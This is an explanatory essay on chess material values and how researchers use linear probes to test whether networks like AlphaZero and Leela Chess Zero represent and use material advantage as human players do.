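# Material advantage in chess, and whether a neural network uses it as people do

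## The question, and the networks it is asked of

In chess, "material" means the pieces a player still has on the board. Players give each piece a conventional point value (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9), add up the points on each side and subtract the opponent's total from their own. The difference is the material balance, and a player with a positive balance has a material advantage. Since the side with more material usually wins, the balance is also a quick forecast of the result. Modern chess programs forecast the result too, using neural networks. These are large functions containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Several of these networks learned the game without anyone giving them the point values.

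Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained two small networks to play chess on reduced boards. They could tell from the numbers inside each network whether the player to move had more pieces than the opponent. They called this concept "material advantage" and remarked that a person normally treats it as a sign of who will win. They wrote, "we cannot guarantee that our model has made the same connection", though they thought the most natural guess was that it had. Earlier in the paper, they explain that the concept appears so soon in training because it is a simple and good predictor of the winner. That is a reason why the count would help a network, but it doesn't show that the network benefits from it.

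The caveat also applies to much bigger networks than theirs. To understand what it would take to remove it, we need to know roughly how a network gets from a board position to a move.

### From the board to a prediction

AlphaZero, presented by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, set the pattern that most later chess networks follow. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network in detail. The network receives a position as a stack of 8×8 grids called input planes. Each of the first twelve planes shows where one side's pieces of one type stand. The plane for a player's knights, for instance, has a 1 on every square occupied by one of those knights and a 0 everywhere else. Nine more planes hold information that the placement of the pieces doesn't show, such as castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The network also receives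 the seven preceding positions, which brings the stack to 119 planes. When Black is to move, the board is turned round so that the first six planes always show the pieces of the side to move.

This input marks a queen with a 1 in one plane and a pawn with a 1 in another, so it doesn't contain the point values. Given those values, the material balance is easy to compute by counting the 1s in each plane, multiplying each count by the piece's value, and subtracting one side's total from the other's. A network is therefore given the pieces on the board but has to learn what, if anything, they are worth.

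The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. Once training is over, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one position to the next. AlphaZero has 20 layers with 256 activations for each square, or 16,384 per layer. The layers are convolutional, which means that the values at a square depend on the values at and around that square in the previous layer. Each layer also carries forward a copy of its input and adds its own contribution to it. Hammersborg and Strümke point out that, because of these "skip connections", information from the input can survive deep into a network even if training did not put it there.

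After the last layer, the network splits into two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for every move. In AlphaZero, it covers 73 possible moves from each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 in total, most of which are illegal in any given position. The value head gives a single number for the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A player who thinks "I am a rook up, so I should win" is making a similar estimate. But material could instead affect only the policy head, for example by raising the probability of captures, and a test of the value head alone would miss this.

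### Self-play and search

AlphaZero's weights start out random, and it learns from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the procedure. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move with the help of a search, and scores the final result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to make the following quantity smaller:

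$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the value head's estimate, so the first term grows as that estimate gets further from the actual result. The second term compares the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's final distribution over moves, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. No term refers to pieces, so winning a queen affects training only if it changes the result or the moves the search prefers. If the trained network values material, it must therefore have learned to do so from material's effect on games.

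The training run that McGrath and colleagues studied lasted a million steps, and the program saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Checkpoints let researchers study when in training a concept became readable. The value head also affected the games it was trained on, because in 80% of the self-play games, a side resigned as soon as the value head put its expected score at 5% or less.

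The search is a separate program that calls the network. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one path at a time. Each path starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. When the path reaches a new position, the value head estimates the result there, and the search passes this estimate back up the path. After hundreds of paths, the program plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time.

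AlphaZero's strength comes partly from its network and partly from its search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero in three configurations and rated each in a tournament on the Elo scale, where a higher number means stronger play. AlphaZero reached 1777 when it played the policy head's top move without search, 1992 when it used the value head to evaluate the position after every legal move and played the best one, and 2470 with the full search of 400 simulations. The value-only version still looks one move ahead, according to the paper's appendix, so it isn't quite the network alone.

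The full program is almost 700 points stronger than the bare policy, so good play by the whole system is poor evidence about the network inside it. If the network overrates a pawn that leads into a trap, the search may find the trap and choose another move. To learn how the network uses material, we therefore have to test it with the search switched off. McGrath and colleagues did the same because they wanted to study the "intuitive" part of AlphaZero's play, not its calculation.

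### The systems

Hammersborg and Strümke trained two small versions of AlphaZero, one on a 4×5 board and the other on a 6×6 board. Both learned by self-play with a tree search, the first from 25,000 games and the second from 200,000, while AlphaZero needed about 44 million. These agents are appealing because a university group can train them and because the 4×5 game is simple enough to solve. Hammersborg and Strümke built its full search tree and showed that it is a draw with best play, and their agent draws nearly all its games.

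DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outside researchers mostly work with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation by volunteers. It learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Its input is also similar. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the classic version as 112 planes, including twelve for the pieces in the current position and twelve more for each of the seven earlier positions.

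The middle of the network has changed. In a convolutional network, information passes from square to neighbouring square, so a rook on a1 needs at least seven steps to affect what the network computes about h8. A transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and lets any square draw directly on any other, through a mechanism called attention. Lc0's first transformer dates from August 2022, according to the project's own account, *Transformer Progress* (2024). By February 2024 the transformer's policy head, playing without search, was 270 Elo points stronger than that of the best convolutional Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain for the full engine at over 100 points, and reports that Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one computer cup and won two further events with around 40 entrants each.

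The particular Leela network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) has 15 layers with 768 activations for each square, which makes 49,152 per layer, three times AlphaZero's figure. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same one. (Ruoss and colleagues list the Leela network they tested as convolutional, but the name and dimensions they give match this transformer, so the label is probably a slip.)

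The Maia networks, by contrast, were built to predict what a human player would do, mistakes included. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced the first of them in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia uses AlphaZero's architecture, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) notes, but it was trained only on human games and plays without tree search. There are separate Maia networks for different skill levels; *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) uses Maia-1100 for weaker players, Maia-1500 for intermediate ones and Maia-1900 for stronger ones.

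Maia-2 replaced the family with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an extra input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The rating input is useful for experiments because a researcher can keep the position and the weights fixed and see how the predicted move changes with the rating. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, Maia-3, the newest version, predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2.

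"Expected result" doesn't mean the same thing in all these networks. AlphaZero's value head was trained on games AlphaZero played against itself, and an extra knight may be close to decisive against such an opponent. Maia-3's was trained on blitz games between people on the website Lichess, who quite often blunder away an extra knight. Two value heads may therefore respond differently to the same extra knight and both be accurate for the games they were trained on.

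Stockfish is useful here mainly as a source of definitions for chess concepts. For most of its history it judged positions by a handcrafted evaluation, a scoring formula that people wrote and tuned. The features that Silver and colleagues list include point values for material (with different values in the middlegame and the endgame), the mobility of the pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many others. The evaluation is a weighted sum of these features. The sum is reliable only in a quiet position, one where no capture or check is pending, so Stockfish first ran a short extra search to settle the exchanges.

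Most modern engines have since kept the search but replaced the formula with a small, fast neural network (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*). Stockfish's developers dropped the formula altogether in 2023. Users in a forum thread titled *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* were testing a development build of 18 July that year, and the first official release without the formula, Stockfish 16.1, followed in 2024. The current version, Stockfish 19, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

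Researchers still use the old formula because it turns vague chess terms into exact functions. To test whether a network represents "king safety", they need a number for king safety in each position, and old Stockfish code computes one. McGrath and colleagues took many of their definitions, including the one for material, from Stockfish 8. A good match with such a definition shows agreement with one group of programmers' version of the concept, which is fairly harmless for material but less so for king safety.

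### Reading a quantity, and finding its use

Researchers use a linear probe to look inside the network. They collect a large number of positions (100,000 is typical for AlphaZero), count the material balance of each, and record the activations that each position produces at one layer. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations, with the weights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the balance. Researchers then test the probe on new positions that weren't used to fit it. If it predicts the balance well there, the balance is decodable from that layer. They use a plain weighted sum because a more powerful probe might compute the balance itself from the raw piece positions, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The probe is also separate from the network. Researchers fit it after training, without changing the network's weights, and no later layer receives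 its output.

Hammersborg and Strümke caution that probes can show whether the material count is present in a network, but that finding out what the network does with it requires different evidence. Here, a network uses a quantity if changing that quantity inside the network changes the moves or the expected result it outputs. McGrath and colleagues make the same distinction about their own work on AlphaZero, describing probing as a measure of correlation that cannot establish causes.

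A network can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but the final output favours another. Even a material count that is shown to affect the output may not affect it the way it affects a human player's judgement. For example, the network might react to a missing knight only when choosing captures, or treat every missing knight alike regardless of what the opponent has in return. To claim that a network makes "the same connection" as people is to claim that its expected result changes with the material balance in the same way, and stops doing so in the same situations. Checking this requires a clear account of how people use the count.

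## What material advantage means to chess players

Players think ahead by imagining a move, the likely reply, and so on for as many moves as they can manage, then judging the position at the end of each line. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, notes that this judgement usually takes into account what the pieces are worth. In *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances*, the grandmaster Kaufman (1999) advises players to assess the material first and then allow for where the pieces stand.

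### Counting points and counting pieces

With the conventional values, White's material balance is

$$M = 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,\Delta B + 3\,\Delta N + \Delta P$$

Here $\Delta Q$ is the number of White's queens minus the number of Black's, and the other terms count rooks, bishops, knights and pawns in the same way. The king has no term because each side always has one. A negative $M$ means Black is ahead in material.

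Suppose White has a king and a queen, and Black has a king and three pawns. Players count points, so $M = 9 - 3 = +6$, a large lead for White. Hammersborg and Strümke counted pieces, so by their definition Black has the "material advantage", with four pieces to White's two. The two definitions agree whenever one side has simply lost a piece, but they can disagree once the sides have exchanged pieces of different kinds.

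For a case where the points are level, take an exchange that Kaufman often sees in novice games. White has aimed a knight and a bishop at the pawn on f7, next to Black's castled king. The knight takes the pawn, a rook takes the knight, the bishop takes the rook, and the king takes the bishop. White has given up a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn:

$$M = 5 + 1 - 3 - 3 = 0$$

Each side now has 33 points and 14 pieces, including the king, but they have different pieces, and Kaufman puts Black ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a quarter. To understand his estimate, we need to know how people arrived at the piece values.

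### Where the values come from

The 3-3-5-9 scale is older than any statistics on chess. Pav's collection of historical systems lists it under 1750, with the Modenese school, a group of Italian chess writers. Some later authors preferred decimals, such as the 3.05, 3.5, 5.48 and 9.94 listed under Philidor's name for 1817.

One early attempt to derive the values from the rules used the average number of squares each piece can reach on an empty board, which is 5.25 for a knight, 8.75 for a bishop, 14 for a rook and 22.75 for a queen. If a pawn counts as 1.75, the pieces are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 pawns. The knight's value is right, but those of the bishop, rook and queen are far too high, presumably because other pieces block their lines in real games.

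Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, brought the values into computing. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he proposed that a machine should score positions with a function of this kind:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + M - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta L$$

$M$ is the material balance with the conventional values. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which get in each other's way or are hard for other pawns to protect, and $L$ is the number of legal moves. The king's value of 200 makes losing it outweigh everything else. Material dominates the score, but an isolated pawn subtracts half a point and ten extra legal moves add a full point. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation had the same structure, with many more terms.

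Kaufman's article tried to check the values against game results. He started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, the standard for the title of FIDE Master. He then searched for imbalances such as a rook against a knight and two pawns. For each one, he compared the players' results with those their ratings predicted. Without this comparison, if stronger players tended to end up on one side of an imbalance, that side would look better than it is. He could express every result in pawns by comparing imbalances that differ by one pawn.

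Pav used a statistical model of about three million online games to estimate piece values, and got values similar to the traditional ones for most pieces. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* did the same with self-play games, and its 2020 estimates are also close to the traditional values.

| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modenese school, 1750 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
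| Philidor, 1817 | 3.05 | 3.5 | 5.48 | 9.94 |
| Turing, 1953 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Kasparov, 1986 | 3 | 3.15 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Kaufman, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Pav, 2025 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |

The exact piece values vary between systems, though the order of the pieces is stable. Pav's collection also contains a 1992 system with 7 for the rook and 13.5 for the queen. Which reasonable system a player adopts may not matter much for playing strength. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value by Regression Analysis* describes a test of different versions of the chess program Greko. The version with the conventional values reached a rating of 2552, and one with 3.25 for the minor pieces (knights and bishops), 5.5 for the rook and 11 for the queen reached 2575. The test used so few games that this gap is within the margin of error.

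### What a lead predicts

The standard measure of success at chess is the expected score, which counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. An expected score of $E$ corresponds to an output of $2E - 1$ from AlphaZero's value head, so 76% corresponds to +0.52.

Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan related this score to material in 2007, in a study described on the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*. They took 405,460 games between computers and recorded the material on the board, together with the final result, whenever five moves by either side had gone by without a capture. Their point values were a bit higher than the conventional ones (4 for a knight, 4.1 for a bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen). The results lay close to a logistic curve:

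$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-M/4}}$$

On this curve, a player with level material scores 50%. Being one pawn ahead raises that to 64%, two pawns to 76%, and a knight, which counts as four points on this scale, to 91%. Each further point adds less than the one before because the score can't go above 100%. In a forum thread also titled *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, a contributor compared the curve with a table of results and found a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. In that table, White scored 77.3% when two pawns ahead, and Black scored 74.7% with the same lead. The average, 76.0%, matches the curve.

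The Elo rating system uses a curve of the same shape. A player rated $D$ points above their opponent has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$. Comparing the two formulas shows that a material lead of $M$ points has the same effect as a rating lead of $100M$ points. This is why a strong player can even up a game by starting without a piece.

Those were computers. Pav did the equivalent for people, using Lichess games from 2013 and 2014. Both players had ratings of at least 1200 and at least five minutes each on the clock. He took one random position from each game and fitted this model:

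$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_s\,(s_1 - s_2) + \beta_P\,\Delta P + \beta_N\,\Delta N + \beta_B\,\Delta B + \beta_R\,\Delta R + \beta_Q\,\Delta Q$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that White wins, with a draw treated as half a win and half a loss. $\beta_0$ is White's advantage from moving first, and $s_1 - s_2$ is the difference in rating. (The full model also has a small term for whose turn it is.) The rating term controls for skill, which is a confounder. Better players win more games and also win more pieces along the way, so without this term the piece values would include some of the effect of skill. The other coefficients are the piece values, which were fitted to best predict the results, without using 3-3-5-9 as an input.

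Pav expresses the weights in rating points. Converting them with the rating formula gives the expected score of a player who is one piece ahead of an equally rated opponent:

| Extra piece | Worth in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 68 | 60% |
| Knight | 195 | 75% |
| Bishop | 214 | 77% |
| Rook | 311 | 86% |
| Queen | 650 | 98% |

A queen is worth 9.6 pawns in rating points but looks like only about five in expected score, where a queen adds 48 percentage points and a pawn adds 10. Both figures come from the same fit, and they differ only because the curve that converts rating points to expected score flattens as the advantage grows. Anyone estimating piece values from a person's or a network's forecast of the result therefore has to convert the forecast to log-odds first. Otherwise, even a forecaster who values the pieces at exactly 1-3-3-5-9 will seem to undervalue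 the queen.

Estimates of a pawn's worth vary widely. Pav's is the lowest, at 68 rating points. Fischer and Kannan's curve implies 100. In another forum thread, *Winning percentage and centipawns*, a contributor who starts games from nearly symmetrical positions with unequal material puts it at about 125, or a score of 68%. Kaufman estimates about 200 for masters, which corresponds to a score of 76%.

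Some of this spread is probably due to the strength of the players, but I suspect more of it comes from compensation. A master who is a pawn down has often given the pawn up on purpose and got something in return, so the results of master games understate what a pawn is worth when someone simply loses it. Kaufman corrects for this by assuming that the player who is behind has, on average, compensation for half of the deficit. He calls the assumption "fair but arbitrary", and without it his 200 would be about 100. The forum contributor raises the same problem and avoids it more directly by using symmetrical starting positions. Pav's model has no term for compensation, so his values are probably too low as well.

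The expected score also depends on the players' level, though for most material advantages the difference is small. The Lichess post *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate* sorted 100 million games by rating and found most advantages stable, which surprised its author, who had expected material to matter much less among weak players. Players rated 1200 to 1400 were 4–5% more likely to win when only they had both bishops, about the same as players rated 2200. The big exception was having two minor pieces for a rook, which made players rated 1000 to 1200 only about 8% more likely to win, compared with 35% for those above 2200. The post doesn't describe any correction for differences between the two opponents, so these figures are rougher than Pav's.

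### Engine evaluations in "pawns"

Chess programs also report their evaluations in pawns, which people often mistake for a count of material. An evaluation of +3 is the program's estimate, after a search, of how much the whole position favors White. White could have equal material and a strong attack, or even less material than Black.

The scale isn't tied to the point values either. *PAWN* (2026) estimated piece values by removing pieces and measuring the change in Stockfish's evaluation. With a pawn rescaled to 1, a rook was worth 3.77 and a queen only 5.14. The paper suggests this is because Stockfish has, since version 15.1, calibrated its evaluations to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a side has lost a minor piece, further losses change those chances less and less. Pav's numbers showed the same flattening. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, a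 program can rescale its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order.

Many published curves that seem to show how material affects results actually plot results against engine evaluations. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* does this for about 4,500 games. In *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, plentifulnoodles used games from an online league and found that players scored about 25% from an evaluation of −3, which the post describes as being "down a knight". This happens to match Pav's figure for players who are a knight down, but the two groups of positions differ. The −3 group includes players who have all their pieces but a losing position, and it excludes players who are a knight down but have enough in return.

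These studies are still useful for showing how the curve changes with skill. plentifulnoodles found it steeper for stronger players, and *How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games* found that stronger and weaker players differ most at evaluations between +1 and +6, where weaker players more often fail to win from a good position.

### What the point values leave out

The formula for $M$ adds up the values of the pieces as if each were independent of the rest. The bishop pair is the best-known exception. Kaufman found that a single bishop and a single knight are equal to within a fiftieth of a pawn, but that having both bishops when the opponent doesn't is worth about half a pawn on top of their separate values. A bishop can only reach squares of one colour, so an opponent can avoid a lone bishop by using the other colour. Two bishops together can reach every square and never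 guard the same one, whereas two knights or two rooks often do.

Other counts also show that the pair helps, but they differ on how much. Coulombe (2020), in *Material Imbalances and Game Outcomes*, searched a database of 4.02 million games, mostly between strong players. The side with two bishops won 41–46% of the time against two knights or a bishop and knight, and lost 30–32%. In a much earlier count by the grandmaster Gennady Timoshchenko, reported second-hand in *Chess game data mining*, two bishops beat two knights by 70% to 30%. We don't know who played those games or how he selected them, so I put more weight on Kaufman and Coulombe. The pair may also explain why a bishop is worth 19 rating points more than a knight in Pav's model. The model has no separate term for the pair, so any bonus for it must be included in the bishop's value.

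The side with more points sometimes wins less often. Two rooks count as 10 points and a queen as 9, but in Coulombe's database the queen's side won 49% of games with this imbalance and the rooks' side 31%. The Lichess post reports the same pattern at every level, including above 2200. One possible reason, based on Kaufman's numbers, is that the rooks' advantage depends on the minor pieces. With none on the board, two rooks are worth nearly a pawn more than the queen, but when each side has two or more, the queen is worth as much as the rooks. He also thinks queens do well in practice because the kings are often exposed to checks.

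After the captures on f7, Black is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a quarter on Kaufman's scale. The knight and bishop that White gave up are worth 6.5 and the rook and pawn that White won are worth 6, which puts Black half a pawn ahead. Black still has both bishops and White doesn't, which adds another half. The last quarter comes from having nearly all the rooks and queens still on the board, which Kaufman found favours the side with the minor pieces. Dan Heisman, who republished the article with comments, agrees that Black is better but attributes this to activity rather than material, because White has wasted several moves and Black's pieces are well placed to attack White's king.

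The values also change as the game goes on. Pav fitted his model separately to different stages, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). An extra knight was worth 97 rating points between plies 10 and 19, which gives an expected score of 64%, and 261 points between plies 70 and 79, which gives 82%. The pawn's value rose proportionally faster, so a knight fell from 4.2 ordinary pawns early on to 2.9 by plies 90 to 99, and a queen fell from 16.5 to 8.5. Pawns become more valuable because they can turn into queens if they reach the far end of the board. In Pav's data, a pawn one step from the far end, with no enemy pawn able to stop it, was worth almost exactly as much as a knight.

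Kaufman links the changes to the number of pawns on the board. Rooks need open lines, so they gain value as pawns disappear, while knights lose value because they have less to jump over. For each pawn a side has beyond five, he suggests adding 1/16 of a point to each of its knights and subtracting 1/8 from each of its rooks, and doing the reverse for each pawn short of five. He considers this too complicated for people to use during a game but recommends it for computer programs.

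All these values are for quiet positions. In one of Pav's examples of a position that isn't quiet, White's knight has just captured a Black knight and a Black pawn is about to recapture. White is three points ahead, but only until Black moves. When Pav included every sampled position, a knight was worth 147 rating points and a queen 479. When he removed positions where the next move was a capture, the knight rose to 195 and the queen to 650. Also removing positions with a capture on the move after that changed the values very little.

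The filter is crude, as Pav says, because it also removes positions where a player is about to win a piece for good, and winning pieces is part of how material leads to victory. Kaufman instead required an imbalance to last for six plies. Both methods give piece values for positions where the exchanges are over. While exchanges are still under way, a player has to work out the captures before counting material.

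### Compensation and sacrifice

A side that is behind on points may have compensation, such as more active pieces, an exposed enemy king or better pawns. Deliberately giving up material for compensation is called a sacrifice. Players often measure compensation in pawns to compare it with the material. According to Kaufman, for example, the bishop pair is full compensation for one pawn when the opponent's only bishop is stuck behind its own pawns.

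In his famous 1994 win against Alexei Shirov, Garry Kasparov gave up a rook for a minor piece, a trade known as sacrificing "the exchange". He lost two points of material by the conventional values. In return he got much better placed pieces and a better pawn structure, but he didn't win a pawn or start a forced attack on the king. Kaufman, who considers the game one of the greatest ever played, writes that he and probably most other masters didn't think these advantages were worth nearly two pawns.

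He later changed his mind because of his statistics. Over all positions, the exchange is worth about 1¾ pawns, not two. In this game both queens and a pair of rooks were still on the board, and the players had traded only two pawns, so no file was fully open for a rook to use. He values the exchange at about 1¼ pawns under those conditions. Since Kasparov's positional advantages seemed to be worth more than one pawn, the sacrifice was at least reasonable.

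Strong players correct the material count in two ways. They adjust the values of the pieces to the position, since a rook is worth less than five points on a crowded board, and they consider everything that isn't material. Kasparov would seem to be losing if a player looked only at the count. Strong players still need the count to judge whether his compensation matched the material he gave up.

### Why the side ahead trades pieces

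Players who are ahead usually try to trade pieces of equal value. A trade of knights leaves $M$ unchanged, so the reason must be that the same lead is worth more after the trade.

Kaufman explains this by redundancy. Suppose you have two knights and your opponent has one, with everything else equal. Your knights partly duplicate each other, so if you trade one for your opponent's only knight, you lose less than your opponent does. Trades also simplify the game, which leaves your opponent with fewer chances to recover.

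Pav's figures for different stages of the game fit this, since an extra knight is worth more than twice as much late in the game as early on. But they aren't direct evidence that trading causes the increase, because later positions differ in other ways too. Pav thinks part of the increase comes from late positions being quiet more often.

Good players also know when not to trade. Trading pawns is dangerous for the side ahead, because a player whose extra piece is a minor piece can no longer win once their last pawn is gone. The rule of trading pieces when ahead also has exceptions. With a rook against a knight and two pawns, the side with the rook is slightly behind by Kaufman's count but should still try hard to trade the remaining rooks and queens, because each such trade makes its own rook more useful. On the redundancy argument, a player who is a bishop ahead and has the bishop pair gains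 nothing from trading bishops.

### Four marks of human use

Putting all this together, there are four things we can look for in a network to see whether it uses material as players do.

1. **More material raises the expected result.** If we take a quiet position and give one side an extra piece, that side's expected score should go up. It should go up by less when the side is already far ahead, as in the logistic curves.

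2. **The pieces have roughly the conventional weights.** On the log-odds scale, a knight or bishop should count for about three pawns, a rook for about five and a queen for nine or ten. Given how much the human systems differ, a rook at 4.5 or a queen at 10 is no reason to doubt the match. A network that only counts pieces would fail clearly, because it would prefer three pawns to a queen.

3. **The estimate gives way to compensation and immediate tactics.** Being two points down should matter less in a position like Kasparov's than in one where a player has simply blundered. A knight that the opponent is about to recapture shouldn't raise the expected score as if it were a lasting gain.

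4. **The count guides captures, trades and sacrifices.** This mark concerns the moves and so the policy head. A network that uses material as people do should generally take a piece that the opponent has left unprotected, should be keener on even trades when it is ahead than when it is behind, and should give up material only when it gets something for it.

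## Reading material from a network's activations

Researchers have to find the material balance among a network's activations before they can ask how the network uses it. The activations aren't labeled, and the balance could be spread over hundreds of them, but researchers can search them all at once with a linear probe.

### The probe and its scores

Take one layer of one checkpoint. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of activations that a position produces there (16,384 numbers in AlphaZero), and let $c$ be the quantity to look for, such as the material balance. The linear probe predicts $c$ with

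$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. Some concepts are yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the player to move has more pieces. Then $c$ is 1 or 0, and a logistic probe turns the same sum into a probability:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

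A probability above one half counts as a yes.

To fit either kind of probe, McGrath and colleagues choose the weights that minimise this quantity over $N$ training positions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| + \lambda |b|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the absolute value of each weight. An activation keeps a non-zero weight only if that weight lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty. Most activations don't lower the error enough, so the fit sets their weights to exactly zero and the probe uses only a small part of the layer.

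The data come from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicate positions, McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to fit each linear probe and another 30,000 to choose $\lambda$ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01. They then scored the probe on 30,000 positions they had not used in either step. Testing on new positions matters because a probe with over 16,000 weights can fit chance patterns in its training positions that won't recur in others.

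The score for a linear probe is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \bigl(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\bigr)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$ over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At $r^2 = 0.75$, the squared error is a quarter of what the average alone would give. If the balance typically strays two points from its average, such a probe is typically off by one point.

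For a logistic probe, the score is

$$s = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

on data with equal numbers of yes and no positions. Guessing gets half of them right and scores 0, while 90% accuracy scores 0.8. (The formulas in print contain slips. The one Hammersborg and Strümke give would assign a perfect probe −1, but they describe the score as accuracy corrected for guessing, which is the formula above.)

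### The raw board already contains the balance

Most chess concepts take some work to extract from the input planes. Whether a rook gives check, for instance, depends on where the king is and on what stands between them. Material is different. Let $x_{k,s}$ be 1 if the player to move has a piece of type $k$ on square $s$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_{k,s}$ be the same for the opponent, and let $v_k$ be the piece's point value, with 0 for the king. Then

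$$M = \sum_{k}\sum_{s} v_k\,x_{k,s} \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{s} v_k\,y_{k,s}$$

The $x$'s and $y$'s are the entries of AlphaZero's first twelve input planes, so this equation is a linear probe. It puts a weight of 9 on every square of the player's own queen plane, −9 on every square of the opponent's, 5 and −5 on the rook planes, and so on, with 0 for every other input and $b = 0$. Its error is zero in every position, so a probe fitted to the raw board with no penalty and enough varied positions would reach $r^2 = 1$ without any network.

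The same goes for the number of pieces, with every piece counted as 1 instead of by its point value. The player to move has more pieces if the sum is at least 1, and an unpenalised logistic probe could detect this perfectly from the raw board, given large enough weights and a suitable constant.

The derivation also works for Leela, whose input has the same kind of piece planes.

The material balance is harder to compute from the input of some other chess networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applied sparse and logistic probes to a transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues, which receives the position as a line of text. White's balance is still a weighted sum of the characters that stand for pieces. But to get the balance of the player to move, the network has to reverse the sign when it is Black's turn, and no weighted sum of the characters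 can do that. AlphaZero doesn't need to reverse the sign because its input always starts with the pieces of the player whose turn it is.

A high score for material at some layer may therefore mean only that the layer still represents the board fairly plainly. Later papers tend to omit this caveat. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), for example, cites the AlphaZero study as showing that concepts like "attacks" and "material advantage" have a linear representation in the network. This is informative for attacks, but less so for material, which already has a linear representation in the input.

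### What the penalty and the comparisons add

Each layer of a network can preserve, rearrange or lose information about a position, but it can't add any that the input didn't contain. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a picture, which contains the same information after someone scrambles its pixels or encrypts it but is much harder to understand. A rising probe score means that more of the information is available to an observer who can only form weighted sums.

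The sparsity penalty restricts this observer further, and some arithmetic shows how much. The exact solution for the raw board needs weights on 48 squares for each side's pawns, which never stand on the first or last rank, and on all 64 squares for the other pieces. The sizes of these weights add up to

$$2 \times \bigl(48 \times 1 + 64 \times (3 + 3 + 5 + 9)\bigr) = 2656$$

Even with the smallest $\lambda$, 0.003, the exact solution's penalty is about 8. A probe with all its weights at zero has no penalty, and its error equals the variance of the balance. The exact solution therefore does better only if the variance is above 8, which would mean that the balance typically differs from its average by almost three points. The difference is probably smaller in games between well-matched players. The best sparse probe would then be a compromise, which might give weight to the queens and a few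 common squares for the rooks and ignore most of the pawns.

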